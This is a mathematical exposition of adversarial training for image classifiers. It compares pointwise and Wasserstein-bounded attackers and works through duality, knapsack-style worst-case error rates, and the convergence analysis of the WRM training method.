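# Adversarial training under weaker attack models: convergence and generalization with Wasserstein-bounded perturbations

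## Adversarial training and the limits placed on an attacker

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model, most often an image classifier, on inputs altered to make it fail. At each training step, an algorithm acting as the attacker searches for small changes to the training inputs that raise the current model's error, and the model then trains on the changed inputs. This is meant to keep the finished model accurate under real attacks.

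An attacker who could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog would defeat any classifier, so the attacker needs a limit. Most of the literature lets the attacker move each input by up to a fixed distance. A smaller body of work limits the average distance moved over all the data, or penalizes distance without capping it. Much of what can be proved about the training depends on which limit is chosen.

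### A linear classifier under attack

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple example of an attack on a linear classifier. The classifier, a logistic regression, was trained to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. It misclassified 1.6% of the original images. Moving every pixel by 0.25, up or down according to the sign of that pixel's weight, raised the error rate to 99%, although people can still read the altered digits.

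A linear classifier computes a score $w^\top x + b$, so changing the input by $\eta$ changes the score by $w^\top \eta$. If no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the most harmful $\eta$ changes each one by the full $\varepsilon$, in a direction set by the sign of its weight. This shifts the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. For $n$ pixel values with average absolute weight $m$, the shift is $\varepsilon m n$, so it grows with the number of pixel values even though each still changes by only $\varepsilon$. Even a tiny colour image from CIFAR-10, another standard dataset, has 3,072 pixel values.

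The same method works on deep networks, even though they are not linear. GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, labeled a photograph "panda". Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label to "gibbon" with $\varepsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. Surveys such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprint the picture.

### The min-max problem and one step of training

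Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of adversarial training as one optimisation problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $x$ is an input, $y$ is its label, and $L$ is the loss, a number that is large when the prediction is bad. The set $S$ contains the alterations $\delta$ that the attacker may make, so choosing $S$ means choosing an attack model. The maximum inside the brackets is the inner problem, and its average value is the robust loss. If the robust loss is close to zero, hardly any alteration in $S$ will fool the model, whatever algorithm the attacker uses to find one.

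Each training step starts with a batch of labelled images. With the weights held fixed, the attacker searches $S$ for an alteration of each image that makes the loss as large as possible. The trainer then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the altered images, treating those images as fixed data, and moves the weights slightly against that gradient. Because the alterations were the worst ones for the old weights, the next step requires a new search.

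In a pointwise attack, $S$ is a ball, so each input may move by at most $\varepsilon$ in some norm. The $\ell_\infty$ ball contains the changes in which no pixel value moves by more than $\varepsilon$. The $\ell_2$ ball limits the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. Radii in the two norms are not directly comparable. If all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image move by $\varepsilon$, the change has $\ell_\infty$ size $\varepsilon$ but $\ell_2$ size $\sqrt{3072}\,\varepsilon$, or about $55\varepsilon$.

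The usual way to search such a ball is projected gradient ascent, which the literature abbreviates to PGD because it is gradient descent on the negative loss. For the $\ell_\infty$ ball each iteration computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and $\Pi$ returns the point to the ball by clipping each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. For the $\ell_2$ ball the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length $\alpha$, and the projection shrinks any change longer than $\varepsilon$ back to length $\varepsilon$. Mądry and colleagues started from a random point in the ball and, on CIFAR-10, took seven steps of size 2 with $\varepsilon = 8$, on a pixel scale that runs to 255.

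The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$. This step gives the exact worst case on a linear model, but it can be a very poor guide to the worst case on a deep network. A wide network that Mądry and colleagues trained on one-step attacks classified 95.1% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under the one-step attack and 0.0% under PGD. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports the same collapse on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, where one-step training at a radius of 6/255 left 0.08% robust accuracy.

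Training against PGD works far better, though it lowers accuracy on clean images. In 2017, the wide network scored 95.2% on unaltered images and 3.5% under a 20-step attack after ordinary training, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% after PGD training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists a later CIFAR-10 network with 67.31% robust accuracy in the $\ell_\infty$ norm under AutoAttack, a more demanding set of attacks.

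### The Wasserstein distance and its two uses

The Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two distributions are by the work of turning one into the other. Think of each distribution as a pile of earth of total mass 1. A transport plan, or coupling, lists how much mass goes from each place to each other place, so that the amounts leaving add up to the distribution $P$ and the amounts arriving add up to $Q$. Then

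$$W_p(P,Q) = \Big(\inf_{M}\; \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim M}\,\|z-z'\|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

where $M$ ranges over all such plans.

If a data set has two points, 0 and 10, each with mass one half, and an attacker changes them to 0 and 12, the transport plan with the smallest average distance leaves the first point alone and moves the second by 2. This gives $W_1=\tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac12\cdot 2=1$. (The crossed plan, 0 to 12 and 10 to 0, has an average distance of 11.) The average squared distance is $\tfrac12\cdot 4=2$, so $W_2=\sqrt2\approx1.41$. $W_\infty$ is the largest movement, which is 2. A $W_1$ limit of 1 therefore allows this attack, but a pointwise attacker with $\varepsilon=1$ could not carry it out, because the second point moves by more than 1.

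The term "Wasserstein robustness" covers two different kinds of work. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, place the ball around the data distribution. Their attacker can replace this distribution with any other within a given distance, and so can move some points further than others, as in the two-point example. Labels stay fixed because changing one has infinite transport cost. Sinha et al. use squared distance as the transport cost and don't take the square root, so with Euclidean distance their radius $\rho$ corresponds to $\varepsilon^2$ for a $W_2$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$. For training, instead of fixing the radius, they subtract $\gamma$ times the transport cost from the attacker's objective, which gives the penalised attack.

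Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, define the Wasserstein ball around a single image. They scale the image so that its pixel values sum to 1 and treat brightness as mass on a grid, so the distance between two images depends on how much mass moves and how far. A radius of 0.1 allows the attacker to move 10% of the image's mass by one pixel. In their six-pixel example, shifting the content one pixel to the right is a small change in Wasserstein distance but the largest possible one in $\ell_\infty$. Turning all six pixels slightly greyer is a small change in $\ell_\infty$ but a large one in Wasserstein distance, because mass has to travel halfway across the image.

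Wong and colleagues point out that the two approaches have little in common beyond the Wasserstein distance. When the distance measures the movement of pixel mass, each image has its own budget, none of which can be transferred to another image. The attack therefore resembles a pointwise attack with an unusually shaped ball, which requires its own projection algorithm. This means a theorem about balls around the data distribution does not carry over to balls around images.

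### Convergence and generalization

The theory of adversarial training studies convergence and generalization. Convergence concerns the training set and can mean at least two things. The weaker claim is that the gradient of the robust objective goes to zero, so the weights approach a stationary point. The stronger claim is that the robust training loss becomes small. The classifier at a stationary point may be useless. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained with PGD could end up predicting the same class for every image, although ordinary training of the same networks gave accurate classifiers.

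*Does Order Matter* (2026) defines the robust generalization gap as the robust loss over the data distribution minus the robust loss over the training sample, with both measured under the same attack model. The optimization gap is the difference between the training loss reached and the lowest one possible. In *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022) show that, in expectation, the trained model's loss on new data exceeds that of the best available model by at most the sum of these two gaps. If both are small, the trained model is expected to do nearly as well on new data as the best model in its class can under that attack.

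For ordinary training there are standard answers to both questions, at least under assumptions of smoothness. They break down here for two reasons.

The inner problem is not concave, so gradient ascent is not guaranteed to find the maximum. A network's loss as a function of its input has many local maxima, and Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst alteration is NP-hard for networks with ReLU units, the common kind that output zero for negative input. The loss PGD reaches is therefore a lower bound on the robust loss. A poor attack can also stop training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example in which the attacker must maximise $\max(x',0)^2$ over $-1\le x'\le 1$. The maximum is at $x'=1$, but the function is flat for all negative $x'$, and if the attacker mistakes a point there for the maximum, the gradient for the weights is zero.

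The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found many separate local maxima with nearly the same loss and no extreme outliers. They acknowledged that gradient methods could be missing isolated maxima with much higher loss. The results are decent evidence that PGD approximates the worst case reasonably well on those networks, but they can't support a convergence proof.

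Taking a maximum also makes the objective non-smooth. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with one weight $\theta$, one input $x=1$ and the loss $\log(1+\exp(\theta x))$. Suppose the attacker can move $x$ by up to 0.6. The worst input is then 1.6 for positive $\theta$ and 0.4 for negative $\theta$. At $\theta=0$ the slope of the loss in $\theta$ is half the input, so the slope jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 as $\theta$ rises through zero. Without an attacker, the slope would change smoothly and equal 0.5 at $\theta=0$.

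With a radius of 1.2 the attacker can push the input below zero, to $-0.2$, and the slopes become $-0.1$ and $1.1$. The robust loss is now lowest at $\theta=0$, so training could converge perfectly to a model that ignores its input. Liu and colleagues prove that all-zero weights are also optimal beyond some radius for linear classifiers with three or more classes.

For general models, they bound the difference between the robust gradients at two settings of the weights by

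$$L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + 2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$$

where $L_{\theta\theta}$ and $L_{\theta x}$ say how fast the ordinary gradient changes with the weights and with the input. The second term does not shrink as the two settings approach each other. Standard proofs for stochastic gradient descent need it to be zero, and with it in place Liu and colleagues can no longer guarantee that training reaches a stationary point.

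Even with an optimal attack, a training step may not reduce the robust loss. Mądry and colleagues had justified using the gradient at the attacked input by Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at the worst input, when that input is unique, equals the gradient of the maximum loss. They inferred that any optimal attack with a nonzero gradient gives a direction in which the robust loss falls. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) refuted this with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*.

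The one-weight model with radius 1.2 shows how it can fail. At $\theta=0$ every input has the same loss, $\log 2\approx0.693$, so 2.2 is an optimal attack. The gradient at that attack is 1.1, and a step against it makes $\theta$ negative, say $-0.1$. The attacker then switches to $-0.2$, and the robust loss rises to 0.703. It is less clear how much such ties between attacks matter in practice. Latorre and colleagues found that a corrected direction made robustness on CIFAR-10 rise faster early in training, but that plain PGD still performs better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation (a common rescaling layer). They say that current theory cannot explain why.

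In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan et al. prove that training may also fail to converge when the attacker and classifier alternate exact best responses, even for a linear classifier in a game with a unique, robust equilibrium.

Complexity theory gives a broader reason for pessimism. In *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) showed that finding a point where neither player gains by a small move is PPAD-hard, roughly as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium. Their proof needed constraints that tie the two players' choices together, which adversarial training does not have. In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) showed that the problem stays hard without such constraints, when each player's choices are confined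 to a separate box. These are worst-case results over all smooth functions, and the problem may well be easier for the loss of a real network.

The same lack of smoothness causes problems for generalization theory. One standard argument shows that training on two data sets that differ in a single example produces weights that are close to each other. Xiao and colleagues explain that this argument relies on a smooth loss, and that maximizing over the attacker's perturbations makes the loss non-smooth.

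Both difficulties depend on the attack model. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2021) proves that the smoothness of the robust loss varies with the constraint on the attacker, and Bernasconi and Castiglioni note that many algorithms converge at polynomial rates once the attacker's inner problem is concave. Sinha and colleagues chose to penalize distance because a large enough penalty makes that problem concave when the loss is smooth.

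## Which attackers are weaker, and by what measure

One attacker can be weaker than another in at least four ways. The simplest is to have fewer alterations to choose from. If attacker B can make every alteration that attacker A can, then A's best attack on any model does no more damage than B's. For example, a pointwise $\ell_\infty$ attacker with $\varepsilon = 4/255$ is weaker in this sense than one with $\varepsilon = 8/255$.

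The penalised attack replaces the limit on the perturbation with a penalty on its size. Whether it does less damage than an attack with a fixed radius depends on the penalty weight $\gamma$ and on the model.

Some attackers are weak only because they search badly. FGSM, for example, searches a given ball less well than PGD does. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) note in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* that earlier papers justified their training methods with a distributional attack but tested the trained networks with pointwise attacks.

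Random noise is weak for another reason. It replaces the maximum over alterations with an average. The linear classifier discussed earlier has a worst-case shift of $\varepsilon m n$. If each pixel value instead moves up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random, most of the changes cancel. When all $n$ weights have size $m$, the typical shift is $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$, which is about 55 times smaller for a CIFAR-10 image.

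A Wasserstein budget also involves an average, but it is the average distance that the attacker moves the data points. The attacker still picks the worst distribution that the budget allows.

### The pointwise attack is a $W_\infty$ attack

Let $Q$ be the data distribution, $P$ the distribution after the attack, and $\ell$ the loss of a fixed model. With labels held fixed,

$$\sup_{P:\,W_\infty(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x,y)] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\sup_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(x',y)\Big]$$

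The left side is the worst loss over a ball of distributions, and the right side is the robust loss of ordinary adversarial training.

The left side is no larger than the right because, for any $P$ in the ball, some transport plan turns $Q$ into $P$ without moving any mass further than $\varepsilon$. The loss at any point where mass from $x$ ends up is therefore at most the maximum loss within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Averaging over the data gives the inequality.

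For the other direction, suppose the attacker moves each $x$ to the point in its ball with the highest loss, or to a point with loss arbitrarily close to the supremum if no maximum exists. No mass moves further than $\varepsilon$, so the new distribution lies in the $W_\infty$ ball, and its average loss equals the right side or comes arbitrarily close to it. A $W_\infty$ attacker could also split the mass of one image among several altered versions, but their average loss can't exceed the supremum over the ball.

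The second step assumes that the rule sending each $x$ to its worst point is measurable. Otherwise, the moved data may not form a probability distribution. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, justify the step for a very broad class of losses and show that, for any continuous loss, a single measurable map attains the maximum. Measurability isn't a problem on a finite training set.

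Ordinary adversarial training is already a distributional method, with $p=\infty$. With a finite $p$, the attacker can move some inputs farther by moving others less.

### At equal radius the distributional attacker is stronger

If no mass moves further than $\varepsilon$, the average of the distance to the power $p$ is at most $\varepsilon^p$, and so $W_p\le\varepsilon$. Every attack in the $W_\infty$ ball therefore lies in the $W_p$ ball of the same radius. The same reasoning with power means gives $W_1\le W_2\le W_\infty$, so the balls are nested in the opposite order:

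$$B_\infty(\varepsilon)\subseteq B_2(\varepsilon)\subseteq B_1(\varepsilon)$$

The $W_1$ attacker has the most options. Bai and colleagues call the distributional attacker strictly stronger than the pointwise one, a result they credit to Staib and Jegelka. The distributional attacker's set of attacks is strictly larger, but both attackers can do the same damage, for instance when the loss does not depend on the input.

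For example, suppose the inputs are 1 and 7, each with mass one half, and the loss is $x^2$, so the average loss before any attack is 25. A pointwise attacker with radius 1 moves the inputs to 2 and 8, which raises the average loss to 34. A $W_2$ attacker with radius 1 can move them to 1.2 and 8.4, because the squared movements, 0.04 and 1.96, average exactly 1. This raises the average loss to 36.

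With $W_1$, the same radius doesn't limit the loss. Moving a fraction $s$ of the mass from 7 to $7+1/s$ gives a $W_1$ distance of 1 and raises the average loss by $14+1/s$, which grows without bound as $s$ approaches 0. Pixel values have a fixed range, so an attacker on images can't move points arbitrarily far.

For small radii and $p>1$, Bai and colleagues give a formula for the damage. If the loss is Lipschitz in the input, the worst-case loss is, to first order,

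$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]+\varepsilon\,\big(\mathbb{E}_Q\|\nabla_x\ell\|_*^{\,q}\big)^{1/q},\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm (the sum of absolute values, if $\ell_\infty$ measures the movement). For $p=\infty$ the second term contains the average size of the gradient, and for $p=2$ its root mean square. In the example the gradients are 2 and 14, with average 8 and root mean square 10. The formula gives 33 and 35, each short of the exact value by $\varepsilon^2=1$. The advantage of the distributional attacker therefore depends on how unevenly the gradients are spread over the data. If all inputs had gradients of the same size, the two attackers would do the same damage to first order.

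### Strong duality and the price of distance

Theory is nevertheless easier for the stronger attacker in some cases, because one shared budget can be exchanged for one price. Let $W_c(P,Q)$ be the least average cost of turning $Q$ into $P$ under a cost function $c$, with no root taken at the end. For continuous losses and costs, Sinha and colleagues state the duality as

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]=\inf_{\gamma\ge 0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_Q[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)]\Big\}$$

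$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\sup_z\big\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\}$$

The left side is the highest average loss the attacker can cause with budget $\rho$. For squared distance, where $\rho=\varepsilon^2$, a $W_2$ radius of 0.3 means a budget of 0.09.

On the right, $\gamma$ is the penalty per unit of transport cost. The robust surrogate $\phi_\gamma$ is the highest value of the loss minus this penalty that the attacker can reach by moving the data point $z_0$, and $\mathbb{E}_Q$ averages it over the data. The term $\gamma\rho$ adds back the penalty for the whole budget, and the infimum selects the $\gamma$ that makes the formula tight.

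One half of the equality is easy to prove. If $W_c(P,Q) \le \rho$, then $\gamma(\rho-W_c(P,Q))$ is nonnegative for every $\gamma \ge 0$, so adding it to $\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]$ can't lower the total. And $\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]-\gamma W_c(P,Q)$ is at most $\mathbb{E}_Q[\phi_\gamma]$, because the transport plan moves each data point to destinations that are already included in the supremum defining $\phi_\gamma$. Every $\gamma \ge 0$ therefore gives an upper bound, $\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_Q[\phi_\gamma]$, on the worst-case expected loss. By strong duality, the smallest of these bounds equals that loss.

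For the inputs 1 and 7 with transport cost $(x-x_0)^2$, setting $\gamma=6$ makes the surrogate $1.2\,x_0^2$. Its values at the two inputs are 1.2 and 58.8, which average 30, and adding $\gamma\rho=6$ gives an upper bound of 36. The attack found above reaches this bound, so no $W_2$ attack of radius 1 does better.

The left side requires a search over all distributions. The right side requires a separate maximisation at each data point and one number, $\gamma$. The pointwise attack also separates over data points, so the advantage comes from the shape of each maximisation problem. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is Lipschitz with constant $L$, and $c$ is strongly convex with constant 1, as half the squared Euclidean distance is. Then $\ell-\gamma c$ is strongly concave in $z$ whenever $\gamma>L$. It has a single maximum, which gradient ascent finds quickly, and the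 training algorithm of Sinha and colleagues relies on this.

The argument needs both a smooth loss and a small budget. A network with ReLU units has kinks, so it has no finite $L$, and Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth units. The budget must be small because the optimal penalty multiplier never rises as the budget grows. In the example, the multiplier is $1+5/\varepsilon$, which is 51 at radius 0.1 and 6 at radius 1. For a real network, nothing guarantees that the multiplier exceeds $L$ at a useful radius.

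A penalised attacker is no weaker than a budgeted one with the same radius, but nobody chooses that radius in advance. If the attacker's best response at penalty $\gamma$ has transport cost $\rho^*$, no other distribution with cost at most $\rho^*$ can have a higher loss, because it would then have been the better response. The radius also changes with the model. With $\gamma = 6$, the example has radius 1, and doubling the loss to $2x^2$ raises the radius to 2.5. In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) object to training with a fixed $\gamma$ because it may be optimal for some budget but is not guaranteed to be even close to optimal for the intended one.

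The tractability of a penalised attack depends on the curvature of squared distance, so writing an attack in penalised form is not enough by itself. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) discusses a transport cost equal to 0 within distance $\varepsilon$ and infinite beyond it. With that cost, the surrogate is the maximum loss over the ball for every positive penalty weight, which is the pointwise attack with the same hard inner problem.

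### Counting errors as a knapsack problem

When the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, moving an input achieves nothing unless it crosses into the region where the model is wrong. Let data point $i$ have mass $\mu_i$ and lie at distance $d_i$ from the nearest error. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, show that the worst error rate is the solution of a fractional knapsack problem. With $v_i$ for the mass moved from point $i$ into error and a $W_p$ budget, it reads

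$$\max_v \sum_i v_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le v_i\le\mu_i,\qquad \sum_i d_i^{\,p}\,v_i\le\varepsilon^p$$

The attacker's best strategy is greedy. It starts with the points nearest to an error and moves on to farther ones until the budget runs out, usually partway through a point.

In this example, four points each have mass 0.25 and lie at distances 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0, with $\varepsilon=0.3$. The table shows the mass each attacker turns into errors.

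| Distance to an error | $W_\infty$ | $W_2$ | $W_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst error rate | 25% | 56.25% | 68.75% |

The $W_1$ attacker has a budget of 0.3 and uses $0.25\cdot0.2+0.25\cdot0.4=0.15$ to move the two nearest points. With the remaining 0.15, it moves a mass of $0.15/0.8=0.1875$ from the third. The $W_2$ attacker has a budget of 0.09, measured as mass times squared distance. It uses 0.05 to move the two nearest points and the remaining 0.04 to move a mass of $0.04/0.64=0.0625$ from the third.

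Duality gives the same answer. For a point at distance $d$ from the decision boundary, the $W_1$ surrogate is $\max(0,\,1-\gamma d)$, since the attacker moves the point across only if the gain of 1 from an error exceeds the penalty $\gamma d$. At $\gamma=1.25$ the gain equals the penalty for the third point, so its surrogate is zero, and the bound is $1.25\cdot0.3+\tfrac14(0.75+0.5)=0.6875$.

The pointwise attacker can move each point by up to 0.3, but three of the four points need a larger move and the fourth needs only 0.2. The pointwise attacker would need a radius of 0.8 to beat the $W_2$ attacker's 56.25%.

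The ranking holds only at equal radius. On this classifier, a $W_1$ attacker with radius 0.05 causes the same 25% error as the pointwise attacker with radius 0.3, and a $W_1$ attacker with a smaller radius causes less. But neither attacker's ball contains the other's, so a different classifier can reverse the order. If all four points were at distance 0.31, the pointwise attacker with radius 0.3 would cause no errors, and the $W_1$ attacker with radius 0.05 would cause 16% error.

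Some of the damage in the table comes from splitting a point, which can't literally be done to a single image. An attacker who had to move each point whole would reach 50% under either finite budget. In a large test set, splitting hardly matters because the greedy solution splits at most one point.

However small the budget, a finite-$p$ attacker can cause some errors. Up to a $W_1$ radius of 0.05, the worst error rate in the example is $\varepsilon/0.2$, whereas the pointwise error rate stays at zero until the radius reaches 0.2. This affects which classifier is best. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that for small enough budgets on finite data, minimising the worst-case error selects, among the classifiers with the fewest errors, the one whose correctly classified points lie furthest from an error. Under a pointwise attack on separable data, all classifiers with a margin larger than $\varepsilon$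 are equally good. Ho-Nguyen and Wright's result requires a very small budget; with $n$ equally weighted, separable points, the radius must be below the largest possible margin divided by $n$. For larger budgets, the best classifier maximises the average distance to an error over the most vulnerable fraction of the data, and that fraction equals the worst-case error rate.

The knapsack problem is easy to solve once the distances are known, but they are hard to find for a deep network. An attack algorithm that finds a misclassified input gives an upper bound on the distance, and therefore a lower bound on the worst error. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) use such attacks to collect candidate inputs and then solve the allocation as a linear program. On one CIFAR-10 network, at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, the lowest accuracies they found were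 55.54% for $W_\infty$, 25.19% for $W_2$ and 12.89% for $W_1$.

The error count also jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary, so the concavity argument can't apply to it. Training uses a smooth substitute such as cross-entropy, which can rank models differently. Le and colleagues prove that, for every $p$ including $\infty$, the only losses that always rank classifiers as the robust error does are positive multiples of the error plus a constant for each label. Cross-entropy is still at least $\log 2$ on every misclassified input, so the robust error is at most the robust cross-entropy divided by $\log 2$. A model with very small robust cross-entropy therefore has few robust errors, but when the robust cross-entropy is large, a lower value need not mean fewer errors.

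### Converting between norms

The nesting of the balls assumes a single norm for measuring changes to an image. If two pointwise attackers are bounded in different norms, neither ball may contain the other. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 allows a CIFAR-10 image to move a Euclidean distance of up to $\sqrt{3072}\cdot 8/255\approx1.74$, so an $\ell_2$ ball must have at least this radius to contain the $\ell_\infty$ ball. The largest $\ell_2$ ball that fits inside the $\ell_\infty$ ball has radius 8/255, or about 0.031, because an $\ell_2$ attacker can put its whole perturbation into one pixel value.

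Neither attacker is weaker than the other at those two radii. An attacker with an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 can change a single value by 0.5, sixteen times the $\ell_\infty$ limit, but can change each value by only about 2.3/255 when spreading the change evenly over the image.

The choice of distance matters for the penalised form, whose guarantee needs a strongly convex transport cost. Squared Euclidean distance qualifies, but squared $\ell_\infty$ distance does not, because once one pixel value has moved by 0.03, moving the others by up to 0.03 adds nothing to the transport cost. A Euclidean budget needs $\rho\approx3.02$ to cover every $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius 8/255, compared with 0.25 for an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5. A larger budget corresponds to a smaller penalty coefficient, and the inner problem is guaranteed to be concave only when that coefficient is large.

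## Convergence when perturbations are penalised by distance

A large enough penalty on distance leaves the attacker with one best response to each data point. Sinha and colleagues built a training method called WRM on this fact and proved that the gradient of its objective goes to zero. The proof also requires the best response to change smoothly with the weights, because a jump in the response puts a kink in the objective.

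### How the best response moves with the weights

Sinha and colleagues assume that the transport cost is strongly convex and that the gradients of the loss are Lipschitz, with four constants. $L_{\theta\theta}$ and $L_{\theta z}$ bound how fast the gradient with respect to the weights changes as the weights and the input change, respectively. $L_{z\theta}$ and $L_{zz}$ do the same for the gradient with respect to the input.

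When $\gamma>L_{zz}$, the attacker's objective $f=\ell-\gamma c$ is strongly concave with constant $\gamma-L_{zz}$, because the slope of $-\gamma c$ falls at a rate of at least $\gamma$ and the slope of $\ell$ rises at a rate of at most $L_{zz}$.

Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the best responses to the same data point under weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. Strong concavity under $\theta_2$, where $z_2$ is the maximum, gives

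$$(\gamma-L_{zz})\|z_1-z_2\|^2\le\nabla_z f(\theta_2,z_1)\cdot(z_2-z_1)$$

Under $\theta_1$ the maximum is at $z_1$, so $\nabla_z f(\theta_1,z_1)\cdot(z_2-z_1)\le0$, and subtracting this from the right side can only increase it. What remains there is the difference between two input gradients at the same point $z_1$. The penalty does not depend on the weights, so it cancels, and the difference is at most $L_{z\theta}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|$. Hence

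$$\|z_1-z_2\|\le\frac{L_{z\theta}}{\gamma-L_{zz}}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|$$

By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of the robust surrogate $\phi_\gamma$ is the weight gradient of the loss at this unique response. It changes for two reasons when the weights move: the weights themselves are different, and the attacked input has shifted. Adding the two effects gives the Lipschitz constant of the surrogate's gradient:

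$$L_\phi=L_{\theta\theta}+\frac{L_{\theta z}L_{z\theta}}{\gamma-L_{zz}}$$

This is Lemma 1 of Sinha and colleagues, applied to the penalised attack. With the penalty, every term in the bound shrinks as the change in the weights gets smaller. The bound of Liu and colleagues for pointwise attacks includes a term that doesn't depend on the size of that change, because the worst input can jump across the ball even when the weights change only slightly.

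### The algorithm and its rate

At each step, WRM draws a data point and runs gradient ascent on $\ell-\gamma c$, starting from the clean example, until this objective is within $\epsilon_{\mathrm{in}}$ of its maximum. The penalty discourages large perturbations, so WRM does not clip or project the result. It then updates the weights as in standard adversarial training.

Let $F$ be the average of $\phi_\gamma$ over the distribution that the algorithm samples from. If it samples from a finite training set, $F$ is the training objective. Let $\Delta_F$ be the height of the starting value of $F$ above its lowest value, and let $\sigma^2$ bound the variance of the single-example gradients. With a constant step size proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, Theorem 2 of Sinha and colleagues gives, after $T$ steps,

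$$\frac1T\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}\|\nabla F(\theta^t)\|^2\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{\frac{8L_\phi\Delta_F}{T}}\;+\;\frac{2L_{\theta z}^2}{\gamma-L_{zz}}\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{in}}$$

The proof is the usual one for smooth non-convex training. With an exact attack, a step of size $\alpha$ lowers $F$ by at least about $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\|\nabla F\|^2$, minus a noise term of order $L_\phi\alpha^2\sigma^2$. The steps together cannot lower $F$ by more than $\Delta_F$, so the squared gradient norm cannot stay large over many steps.

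The $1/\sqrt T$ rate applies to the squared gradient, so halving the gradient itself takes 16 times as many steps. Stochastic gradient descent without an attacker has the same standard rate. The attacker adds the inner ascent steps and a larger smoothness constant, but does not change the power of $T$.

The last term does not depend on $T$, so longer training will not reduce the error from an inexact attack. More ascent steps will, and they take little extra compute because gradient ascent on a smooth, strongly concave function shrinks its error by a constant factor at each step.

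When the loss is convex in the weights, the objective itself converges, not only its gradient. The surrogate is then a maximum of convex functions, so it is convex too, and Sinha and colleagues note that known methods reach its minimum at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$.

### Logistic regression as the penalty falls

One example uses the logistic loss $\log(1+\exp(-y\,w^\top x))$ with label $y=\pm1$, weight norm at most 2 and transport cost $\tfrac12\|x-x_0\|^2$. The largest curvature of the loss in $x$ is $\|w\|^2s(1-s)$, where $s$ is the predicted probability of the wrong label. Since $\|w\|^2\le4$ and $s(1-s)\le\tfrac14$, $L_{zz}=1$.

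Now set $\gamma=3$. At the best response, the input gradient of the loss equals three times the displacement. That gradient has length $\|w\|s$, which is below 2, so the attacker moves the input by less than $2/3$. Ascent with step size $1/3$ takes a simple form:

$$x\leftarrow x_0+\tfrac13\nabla_x\ell(x)$$

The gradient on the right changes no faster than $x$ does, so each step leaves at most a third of the distance to the maximum. In one dimension, with $w=2$, $y=1$ and $x_0=0.5$, the first four steps give 0.321, 0.270, 0.255 and 0.250, and the limit is 0.2475. The attack raises the loss from 0.313 to 0.476.

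If all inputs, including attacked ones, have length at most 1, we can take $L_{\theta\theta}=\tfrac14$ and $L_{\theta z}=L_{z\theta}=\tfrac32$, which gives $L_\phi=0.25+2.25/(\gamma-1)$.

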